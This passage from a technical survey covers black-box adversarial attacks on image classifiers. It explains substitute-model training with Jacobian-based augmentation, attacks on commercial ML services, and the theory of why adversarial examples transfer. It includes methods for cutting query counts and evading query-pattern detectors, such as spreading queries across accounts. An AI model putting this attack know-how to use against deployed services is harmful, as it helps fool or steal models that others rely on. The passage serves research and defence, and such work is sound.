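Step 5 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If S_ρ is the set of inputs in round ρ, the set for the next round is:

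S_ρ₊₁ = {x + λ · sgn(J_F[O(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ

J_F[O(x)] is the row of the substitute's Jacobian at x for the class that the target assigned to x. The sign function, sgn, works as in FGSM, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The braces contain the new inputs, and the last term keeps the old ones.

Suppose the target labels a seed image as a 3. In the substitute, the derivative of the output for 3 is 0.8 with respect to one pixel and −0.02 with respect to another. The attacker makes a new image by brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1, since only the sign of each derivative matters. The other 782 pixels shift by 0.1 in the same way, and the attacker then gets the target's label for the new image. JSMA uses the same table of derivatives to rank the pixels and changes only a few.

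The attacker has to choose queries carefully because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Even if each of an image's 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits. Among all shifts that move no pixel by more than λ, the sign rule produces approximately the largest change in the substitute's output. If the output hardly changes, the target will probably return the label the attacker already expected. If it changes quickly, a boundary between classes may be near, and the target's label helps the attacker place that boundary correctly. Papernot and colleagues aimed to copy the target's boundaries, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy.

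As printed, the formula raises the substitute's output for the class the target assigned, which moves the input further into that class. Juuti and colleagues instead describe the step using the gradient of the loss, which moves the input towards another class and produces an input identical to an FGSM example. Both versions move the input in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output.

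Juuti and colleagues also tested whether this direction matters by replacing the Jacobian step with random changes in brightness. After 102,400 queries on MNIST, the random changes gave somewhat lower agreement with the target (88.9% compared with 96.0%) but much lower untargeted transfer (27.0% compared with 77.0%).

### Reducing the number of queries

The dataset doubles in every round, so n seeds become n · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. The attacker keeps the old labels, so the total number of queries equals the final size of the dataset. With 100 seeds, six rounds take 6,400 queries and ten rounds take 102,400. That many requests could be expensive on a paid service and might attract attention.

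Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow slowed this growth in queries with reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. After the first σ rounds, the attacker makes new inputs from only κ randomly chosen members of the set, so each later round adds κ queries. For n seeds and ρ rounds, the total is n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries.

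They also made the step size alternate between positive and negative:

λ_ρ = λ · (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ at 3, the step is positive for three rounds, negative for the next three, and so on. Without this change, repeated steps push many pixels below 0 or above 1, and the attacker has to cut them back to the allowed range, so the new images add little to the training set. When the target was a neural network, the alternating step raised the share of test images on which the substitute matched the target from 78.01% to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered that share to 82.90%, which was still higher than the original method achieved with many more queries.

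Papernot and colleagues found that tripling the step size λ to 0.3 reduced the transfer rate from 22.35% to 10.82% when they crafted the examples with an ε of 0.25.

### Trials on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues first attacked a model hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images, and the service trained a classifier for 36 hours without revealing its architecture or training method. MetaMind reported an accuracy of 94.97%.

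The researchers trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits, ten of each, that they wrote with a laptop trackpad and converted to the MNIST format. Both substitutes were convolutional networks. They then altered all 10,000 MNIST test images with FGSM and counted how many the MetaMind model misclassified.

| | 150 MNIST test images | 100 handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
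| Substitute accuracy, seeds only | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| After two rounds | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| After four rounds | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| After six rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Transfer rate at ε = 0.3 | 84.24% | 78.72% |

The substitute seeded with handwritten digits misclassified a third of the test images, but its adversarial examples were almost as effective as those from the more accurate substitute, and slightly more effective at an ε of 0.2. Some of the difference between the two substitutes may be due to the number of seed images, since six doublings of 150 images would give 9,600 queries, compared with 6,400 for the handwritten set. Both transfer rates include the roughly 5% of images that the target would have misclassified anyway.

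For the models hosted by Amazon and Google, the researchers again uploaded MNIST and used 100 test images as seeds. Each hosted model classified about 92% of unaltered test images correctly. The table gives the share of altered images that each misclassified, at an ε of 0.3:

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
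|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, the type of model for which adversarial examples transferred most easily between versions trained on separate data. The high rates against Amazon are therefore weak evidence of how more complex targets would fare. Google did not disclose its method. The researchers chose and uploaded the training data for all three services but had no control over how the services trained their models. Later tests covered commercial models trained on data the researchers had not supplied.

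All these rates depend heavily on ε. On an MNIST network that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the transfer rate was 22.35% at an ε of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5. Juuti and colleagues reran the attack with 102,400 queries and a shift of about 0.25 and got 24.4%, close to the original 22.35%. Dividing the same total shift into 11 smaller FGSM steps raised their rate to 57.4%. *ZOO* (2017) reports a rerun at an ε of 0.4 with a substitute that had the same architecture as the target. The rate was 40.6%, compared with the 75.74% that Papernot and colleagues had reported for a matching architecture at that ε.

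### How good the substitute has to be

For a second task, Papernot and colleagues used GTSRB, a German collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They trained a target on 35,000 images and then trained three substitutes, two starting from 1,000 test images and one from 500. After six rounds, the two that started with 1,000 images were 71.42% accurate and the other was 60.12% accurate. At an ε of 0.3, the transfer rates ranged from 64.24% to 69.03%, and the least accurate substitute did as well as the others or better. Halving the number of starting images therefore did not visibly reduce transfer, but even 500 images would grow to 32,000 queries in six rounds, nearly as many as the images used to train the target.

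Juuti and colleagues criticize this test because GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, and Papernot and colleagues did not keep the signs in the attacker's seeds separate from those in the test. Juuti and colleagues separated them and started with ten seeds per class. After about 110,000 queries, a substitute trained with the Jacobian step agreed with the target only 39.6% of the time, but every untargeted adversarial example crafted on it succeeded. This supports the view that a substitute can be useful to an attacker even if it copies the target poorly.

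The substitute's architecture mattered somewhat more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its impact "limited". They tested nine substitutes against one MNIST network at an ε of 0.4. A substitute with the target's own architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%. The five other convolutional networks had rates between 61.17% and 65.95%, and the three without convolutional layers had rates between 43.48% and 54.45%. The gap narrowed with larger perturbations, and the rates for all mismatched architectures levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%. An attacker who knows that the target classifies images would choose a convolutional network anyway, and lose only about ten percentage points by guessing the details wrong. Juuti and colleagues also found that matching architectures gave better transfer.

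To understand why imperfect copies work, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitute's and target's loss gradients, which determine how FGSM changes each pixel. If the signs were unrelated, an attack on one model would be little better than noise for the other. A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis of unrelated signs for every substitute, with scores from 61,403 to 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and agreement there increased as the dataset grew. However, the substitute with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score, so the score does not measure how useful a substitute will be.

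### Other kinds of classifier

The target does not need to have derivatives, because the attacker only computes the substitute's. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow used this to extend the attack to three more kinds of target: support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes by the widest possible gap; decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature; and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the most similar training example.

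They trained each target on 50,000 MNIST images and grew the substitutes from 100 test images. The table shows the share of test images on which the substitute gave the same label as the target after nine rounds:

| Substitute | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original method | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
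| Network, alternating step | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| Logistic regression, original method | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
| Logistic regression, alternating step | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |

Decision trees were the hardest to copy, perhaps because their output jumps from one class to another instead of changing gradually. An SVM made a poor substitute, matching another SVM on 79.80% of images but the network and logistic regression targets on only about 12%, little better than guessing.

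Adversarial examples also transferred between different kinds of model, though very unevenly. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples crafted on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most robust, with misclassification rates from 0.82% to 38.27%, the highest being for examples crafted on the network itself. All the models in this comparison were trained on the same 50,000 images, so an attacker with different data might do worse.

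### Attacks on defended models

A substitute can be a better guide to the target's mistakes than the target's own gradient. Papernot and colleagues found this when they tested adversarial training, a defence in which the developer also trains the model on adversarial examples. They defended MNIST networks with FGSM examples of one size and attacked them with examples of the same or a larger size:

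| ε in training | ε in attack | Success using the target's own gradient | Success using the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Adversarial training with an ε of 0.15 mostly hid the target's mistakes instead of fixing them. The target's gradient no longer pointed towards them, but the substitute's gradient still did, because the substitute had not been adversarially trained. Papernot and colleagues call this kind of defence gradient masking. Training with an ε of 0.3 made the target much more robust, and the substitute was of little use in attacking it.

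They found the same masking in defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities another network outputs and leaves it with very small gradients near the training examples. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the distilled network, but worked when they crafted the examples on a substitute.

Results like these made the procedure a common test for new defences, and Hashemi and colleagues note that many researchers have used it to support claims of black-box robustness. In their own runs, they used the first 150 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 as seeds. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) used 2,000 MNIST test images and 64,000 queries to train a substitute with about 96% accuracy. In both cases, the supposedly black-box attacker started with fresh samples from the target's data distribution.

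### What the attacker has to know about the data

Papernot and colleagues present their attack as needing no knowledge of the target's training data. This is true of the exact training set, since none of the seeds came from it, but most trials used seeds from the test portion of the same dataset, which has the same distribution. The main evidence that an attacker can manage without such samples is the trial with handwritten digits. Even those were related data, because the researchers knew that the target classified digits, supplied equal numbers of each, and matched MNIST's image format.

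The paper's headline claim is stronger than its description of the method, which calls for seeds "representative of the input domain". Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that success depends on choosing sufficiently similar inputs, and that close knowledge of the subject and the target is likely to help.

Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target model with images of Gaussian noise, in which each pixel is an independent random value from a bell curve, instead of representative inputs. The substitutes failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this was because noise does not represent the input distribution. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) reports a similar failure, in which the substitute learned the labels of its random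 training inputs well but did no better than guessing on real test data.

A substitute model can match its target on random inputs while learning almost nothing about how it classifies digits. Juuti and colleagues tested an older attack that queries random points and then searches along the lines between them for class boundaries. After 102,400 queries, its substitute agreed with the target on random inputs more often than any other substitute they tested. On real digits, it agreed with the target 6.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the attack that began with 100 real images.

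The failure is not universal. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) sent an MNIST network 600,000 images of random black and white pixels and trained a copy with 95.93% accuracy. However, their attacker had the important advantages of knowing the target's architecture and seeing its full probabilities. The probabilities were probably essential, because a classifier rarely labels noise as some of the digits. The network rated 6 the most likely label for only 198 of the 600,000 images, but it returned a probability for 6 every time.

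The type of noise also made a large difference. With about a tenth as many queries, Gaussian noise gave 68.79% accuracy and uniform noise only 11.72%. Noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to have the same value, forming blobs, gave 98.02%. Knowing only that images contain connected shapes helped the attacker more than making ten times as many queries did. But noise did not work for every dataset with images of the same size. On notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, a copy trained on random black and white pixels was only 10.47% accurate, compared with 88.62% for the target.

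Real data may also help an attacker avoid detection. Juuti and colleagues built a detector that measures the distances between a client's queries and raises an alarm if their distribution departs from a bell curve. It caught every earlier query-based attack they tested, including the one by Papernot and colleagues, without false alarms on normal use. According to *D-ADD* (2025), the detector is not sensitive enough to catch some later attacks, including one that sends ordinary images from another dataset. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker might also spread the queries across several accounts.

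### Photographs and larger tasks

Brendel and colleagues objected that nobody had shown the method to work on natural images such as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The traffic-sign trial only partly answers this objection, because signs of one type are designed to look alike. The method itself also gives some reason for doubt, because even a dataset of thousands of images consists of altered versions of the same few seed images. With λ at 0.1, no pixel can move more than 0.6 from its seed value after six rounds.

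Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, tested the method on harder datasets, with 100 seeds and six rounds of augmentation. They compared it with querying the target on uniform noise and on images from a different public dataset. The table shows the accuracy of each substitute:

| Target's task | Target | 100 seeds, augmented | Noise | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.04% | 62.65% | 37.59% | 47.26% (MNIST) |
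| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.25% | 17.16% | 77.68% | 92.77% (CIFAR-10) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.43% | 12.80% | 18.61% | 89.86% (CIFAR-10) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 92.26% | 25.11% | 10.00% | 82.56% (CIFAR-100) |

Seeds from the target's distribution were not enough on the three harder tasks. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute this partly to how closely the new inputs resemble the seeds. CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles worked far better against the house-number and traffic-sign classifiers. A large, varied dataset seems to have been more useful than a few examples from the target's distribution. The comparison is uneven, however, because 100 seeds grow to only 6,400 queries in six rounds, while the attacker with another dataset sent its entire training set. For GTSRB, 100 seeds are also only about two per class, far fewer than Papernot and colleagues used. Kariyappa and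 colleagues' own attack replaces the seeds with a generator, a network trained to produce useful queries.

These figures are accuracies, and the traffic-sign experiments suggest that an inaccurate substitute can still produce adversarial examples that transfer. *ZOO* measured transfer directly on CIFAR-10, using substitutes trained on data augmented from 150 test images. FGSM examples fooled the target 76.1% of the time, but with an ε of 0.4, which is a very large change to a photograph. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is designed to find smaller perturbations, succeeded 25.3% of the time. When the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong class, the rates fell to 11.48% for FGSM and 5.3% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. *ZOO* gives no success rate for the substitute attack on ImageNet, describing it as impractical at that scale because it would require training a very large substitute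 and an enormous amount of augmentation.

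## Theory of why similar training data makes attacks transfer

A perturbation crafted on a substitute fools the target only if the two models react to it similarly. For small perturbations, the approximate effect on the target can be calculated from both models' gradients without using the training data, so similar data can help only by making the gradients more alike.

### The first-order formula

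Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's loss at the same input. If the target's loss is nearly linear around the input x, a perturbation δ changes it by about:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≈ δ · g

The dot means that each feature's change is multiplied by the target's derivative for that feature, and the products are added up. Suppose the attacker may use a perturbation of L2 length e, where the L2 length, written ‖ ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker cannot see g and so moves the full distance along ĝ, which makes δ equal to e · ĝ/‖ĝ‖. The gain in the target's loss is then:

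gain ≈ e · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = e · ‖g‖ · R, where R = (ĝ · g)/(‖ĝ‖ · ‖g‖)

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If R is negative, the attack lowers the target's loss, which makes the correct answer more likely.

With a perturbation of length 0.5, a target gradient of size 2 and an alignment of 0.3, the gain is 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would gain 1.0. An alignment of 0.3 is still far better than chance, because two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

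This derivation comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which measures transfer by the target's loss on the altered input. The result is exact only if the loss is linear over the whole perturbation. A higher loss also does not guarantee a wrong answer, since the input may have started far from the boundary between classes.

The most effective perturbation depends on how the attacker's limit is defined. Under an L-infinity limit, it is the FGSM perturbation, which uses only the signs of the derivatives, so the substitute can be wrong about their sizes as long as it gets most of the signs right. If the limit is on the sum of all the changes, the attacker should change the features with the largest derivatives. Saliency maps select features on a similar basis, so they depend on the substitute being right about which derivatives are largest.

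### Why changing few pixels is riskier

Suppose an image has four pixels, and brightening each by one unit raises the two models' losses by these amounts:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An attacker who brightens the substitute's top two pixels by one unit each expects a gain of 7 but gets 1.5 on the target. Spreading the same two units evenly over all four pixels gains 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 3.75. Brightening the target's own top two pixels would have gained 6.

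This example is only an illustration. If the target's derivatives were 3, 3, 0.5 and 1, changing the substitute's top two pixels would gain 6, while spreading would still gain 3.75. In both cases, 3.75 is the average gain over all six possible pairs of pixels. A map unrelated to the target would therefore do as well as spreading on average, but its gain could range from 1.5 to 6. A map that resembles the target's would do better on average. Choosing few pixels is riskier because the result depends more on whether the substitute ranks them correctly.

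Demontis and colleagues found a related effect in random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and an attack made it misclassify an image by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A perturbation that changes almost every pixel is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree, while one that changes only a few features will leave many trees unaffected. In a test on Android malware, forests were much more robust to sparse attacks.

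### How much the substitute depends on its sample

The alignment between two models can vary even if their training data come from the same distribution, because each model also learns peculiarities of its own sample. Demontis and colleagues measure this with the variance of the substitute's loss on a given attacked input when the substitute is retrained on fresh samples. If three substitutes trained on separate samples all have a loss of 2, the variance is 0, while losses of 0, 2 and 4 have the same average but a variance of 2.67. An attacker who trained only the substitute with a loss of 4 would overestimate the perturbation's effect.

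The argument that high variance leads to poor transfer is informal, but their experiments supported it. They trained targets to distinguish 8s from 9s on 5,900 MNIST images and gave the attacker 5,900 different images with their true labels. The attacker made no queries. For each type of classifier, they compared a complex version with a simpler one, usually made by penalising large weights more strongly. The simpler versions had losses that varied less and made better substitutes on average, even when the attacker used only a fifth of the images. Attacks also came closer to the success of a direct attack when the substitute's gradients aligned better with the target's.

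Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker can succeed with almost no knowledge of the model and without querying it, provided they can get a small amount of similar data. The experiment shows that such data can be enough, but not that it is necessary, because the attacker's images always came from the same source as the target's.

Their analysis also suggests why the exact training set might be more useful to an attacker than fresh samples. Training the substitute on the same data removes one cause of difference between the models, which should matter most for complex models that change a lot with the training sample. This would fit the early MNIST experiment, in which amplified perturbations transferred far better between networks trained on the same half of the images.

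### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of what models trained on similar data have in common. It argues that datasets contain "non-robust features", which help to predict the correct class but which a tiny change to the input can reverse. A feature here is any number computed from the input, not just a single pixel. Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, so models that learn from the same distribution tend to pick up the same non-robust features. An attack that reverses these features to fool one model can therefore fool the others.

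In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a pattern f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that f tends to have the same sign as the label. The pattern is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A fragile pattern is useful but not robust.

Suppose a classifier uses two independent measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the classes equally well. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 moves it from the first class's average to the second's and lowers the classifier's score by 2. Lowering the first measurement by the same amount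 lowers the score by only 0.2.

The weights depend only on the distribution, so two people with large, separate samples from it would get nearly the same classifier, and their gradients would align almost perfectly. But if the attacker's data came from a source in which the second measurement had a standard deviation of 1, the attacker's weights would be 1 and 0.1, and the alignment with the target would fall to about 0.2. The attacker's classifier would suit the attacker's data, but it would nearly ignore the measurement that makes the target easy to fool.

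For tasks of this type, in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, Ilyas and colleagues prove that a model's vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distances that limit the attacker. They do not prove a theorem about transfer, and their evidence for real images is experimental.

In the main experiment, they took training images, chose a different label for each, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign that label. To a person, every image in the new training set looked mislabelled. They then trained new networks on this set and tested them on normal, unaltered images:

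| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed labels is the harder test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call normal dogs cats. But the network classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in normal images. A later analysis by Gabriel Goh found that with random labels, a little information from the visible content may have leaked into the training set, but this cannot explain the result with fixed labels.

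To connect these patterns with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool one network, a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the perturbed images. The theory predicts this result, but the evidence is a correlation across only five architectures.

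Some adversarial examples do not rely on shared patterns. Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, deliberately constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. Fragile patterns can therefore explain why many attacks transfer without implying that all attacks must transfer.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

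There are usually many directions that work against a target, so an attacker does not need to find the one where it is weakest. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove that up to 1/α² (rounded down) mutually perpendicular directions can have an alignment of at least α with a given gradient, capped at the number of features. If the attacker's limit allows a perturbation five times as long as the shortest one that works, then under the first-order formula any direction with an alignment of at least 0.2 is good enough, and up to 25 perpendicular directions meet this condition.

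They used this result to look for such directions in MNIST networks, with perturbations of L2 length 5:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the substitute, on average | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target, on average | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the substitute | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

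The convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, though random mixtures still often fooled both. These counts were measured on pairs of models that learned the same task from the same dataset, so they do not separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared task.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' class boundaries. Along the direction of an attack on the substitute, the substitute's boundary was 1.64 from the original image on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the substitute's. With an adversarially trained target, this gap was 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries in either case.

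*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gives a simple proof that whether an adversarial example transfers depends only on where the two models' decision boundaries lie relative to it. This is almost true by definition, but it means that training data affect transfer only by shaping those boundaries. Two models with the same boundaries make the same mistakes, even if they were trained on different data.

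### An attack from class averages, and a case where transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues show that, for some simple tasks, an attacker can use the data without training a substitute. The attacker subtracts the average image of one class from the average image of another and shifts an input along the difference. Their theorem has two main conditions. The target's last layer must give enough weight to the difference between the class averages, and its earlier layers must roughly preserve the direction of the shift. If both hold, the theorem guarantees only that the attack has a nonzero probability of fooling the target.

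In practice the attack did much better than that on models that distinguish 3s from 7s. With a shift of L2 length 4, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network did not meet the theorem's conditions, but its accuracy still fell from 99.9% to 76%. An attacker needs enough examples of each class to estimate the averages, but does not need the target's training set or architecture.

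Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose a more general version of this idea in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. They hypothesise that an attack transfers well if it moves an image away from the distribution of its own class, because most models handle unfamiliar inputs badly. A targeted attack instead moves the image towards the distribution of the chosen class. The true distribution is unknown, so they fine-tune the substitute until its gradient approximates the direction in which images become more typical of a class. Their attacks, particularly the targeted ones, transferred better than earlier attacks. This supports the hypothesis but does not prove it. The method also directly uses knowledge about the data distribution.

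Even identical training data do not guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model computes this product, but a linear model cannot and has to rely on the rest of the image.

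On the original images, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. On the altered images, both models remained easy to fool, but standard gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this. Still, the result disproves the claim that adversarial examples always transfer between two accurate but vulnerable models.

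### Smoothness and similarity

The first-order formula uses gradients at the original input, but gradients change as the attacker moves away from it. A model is smooth if its gradients change slowly. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures smoothness by how sharply the loss curves around an input, and combines it with gradient alignment in a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The paper counts an attack as transferred only if both models classify the original input correctly and misclassify the altered one.

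The bound depends on alignment as C − k√(1 − R), where C and k are positive and R is the lowest alignment over all inputs. It is higher for smoother substitutes and for better alignment. This part is proved, but real networks align poorly even on average. Zhang and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.141 for an ordinary pair of CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures. At that value the square root is 0.93, close to the 1 it would be with no alignment. The bound shows what helps an attacker but is too loose to predict a success rate.

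Zhang and colleagues used smoothness and similarity to explain why a little adversarial training makes a model a better substitute, while a lot makes it a worse one. They found that with more adversarial training, a model's smoothness rises quickly and then levels off, while its similarity to ordinary targets keeps falling. They conjecture that this trade-off largely determines transfer. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, smoothness and similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success between substitutes. On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more as perturbations grew, as one would expect if gradients change along the path of the perturbation.

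A further hypothesis is that the target's and substitute's gradients will probably align less well if the two models learned from sufficiently different distributions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering the substitute's training data in standard ways. Blending pairs of images and their labels reduced the gradient alignment with an ordinary target from 0.141 to 0.035, and masking out parts of images reduced it to 0.103. Changes that affected the labels generally reduced alignment the most.

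They then allowed the target's training data to differ too. They hypothesized that a substitute trained on the normal data would align better, on average over many possible targets, than one trained on altered data. The table compares three substitutes: one with ordinary training, one trained on data altered in the same way as the target's, and one trained on normal data with two techniques that improve smoothness and alignment. Success rates are for untargeted attacks.

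| Alteration to the target's data | Alignment, ordinary | Alignment, matched | Success, ordinary | Success, matched | Success, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended images and labels | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.25% | 54.43% | 94.49% |
| Patches pasted between images | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.49% | 54.57% | 97.57% |
| Parts of images masked out | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.33% | 79.11% | 97.02% |
| Softened labels | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.34% | 46.66% | 96.92% |

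Matching the target's data improved alignment in all four cases but lowered the success rate in three. The altered data also made the substitute less suitable in other ways, which the better alignment did not offset. Adversarially trained targets were an exception. Against the more strongly trained of two such targets, matching raised the success rate from 22.49% to 69.56%, while the improved substitute in the table reached 47.11%.

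These results support the hypothesis about average alignment and show that an attacker can often gain more from better training methods than from matching the target's data. However, all the altered datasets were versions of the same CIFAR-10 images, so the tests cover differences in how developers process data but not the case where an attacker has to collect photographs from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues do not prove either hypothesis about data.

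### Bounds based on the discrepancy between models

A more recent approach treats the attacker's possible substitutes and the possible targets as two populations of models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, define the risk of an adversarial example as its average failure over a population, measured by a loss. The simplest version of their bound assumes that this loss lies between 0 and 1:

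risk on targets ≤ risk on substitutes + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest difference in average failure between the two populations, over all perturbations that work well on the substitutes. If an example has a risk of 0.05 on the substitutes and the discrepancy is 0.3, its risk on the targets is at most 0.35. This bound follows almost directly from the definition. Zheng and colleagues also prove versions with other measures of difference.

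A real attacker has only a few substitutes, so the full theorem adds a term for the error of judging a population from a small sample. It also replaces the risk on the substitutes with the worst risk in a small neighbourhood of the adversarial example. The attacker should therefore look for a perturbation that still works when changed slightly. The theorem assumes that the attacker draws the substitutes independently from their population. Its sampling term grows with the number of pixels, so a few substitutes may give no useful guarantee for a large image.

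The discrepancy compares models, not datasets. Zheng and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which have very different architectures, can differ substantially even when trained on the same data. Different data could increase the discrepancy, but the theorem does not quantify the increase, and the attacker cannot calculate it because that requires access to the targets.

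### Necessary or only helpful

None of these results requires the attacker to know the training data. The proved results depend on the models' gradients, boundaries or average failures. Training on similar data can make these alike, though the constructed case with 3s and 7s shows that it does not always do so. Querying the target can also make them alike. Tramèr and colleagues note that if an attacker uses queries to copy the target closely enough, any target that is vulnerable to a direct attack is also vulnerable through the copy. In principle, the attacker could make this copy using inputs that look nothing like the training data.

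The case that an attacker needs to know about the training data is stronger if the attacker cannot make queries. In the example of the classifier with two measurements, the fragile measurement might average −0.1 in the attacker's data for the class where it averages 0.1 in the target's. The attacker's weights would then be 1 and −10, and their alignment with the target's would be about −0.98. A perturbation along the substitute's gradient would make the target more confident in the correct answer. An attacker cannot rule this out without queries, access to the model or some knowledge of the target's distribution.

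To guarantee transfer without queries, an attacker would therefore need some knowledge of the data distribution, though not the exact training set. But an attacker needs only a reasonable chance of success, so related data will often be enough if separately collected datasets for the same task usually contain many of the same fragile patterns. Theory does not establish how many of these patterns real datasets share.

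## Controlled experiments that vary the attacker's data

Researchers can measure how much the attacker's data matter by training several substitutes on different data, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how often the resulting adversarial examples fool a target. Few have done this, because each comparison requires new models and it is much easier to train the substitute and the target on the same public dataset. The available studies all found that attacks can transfer between models trained on different data, but the drop in success rate from using the wrong data ranged from very small to almost total.

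### Variation with identical training data

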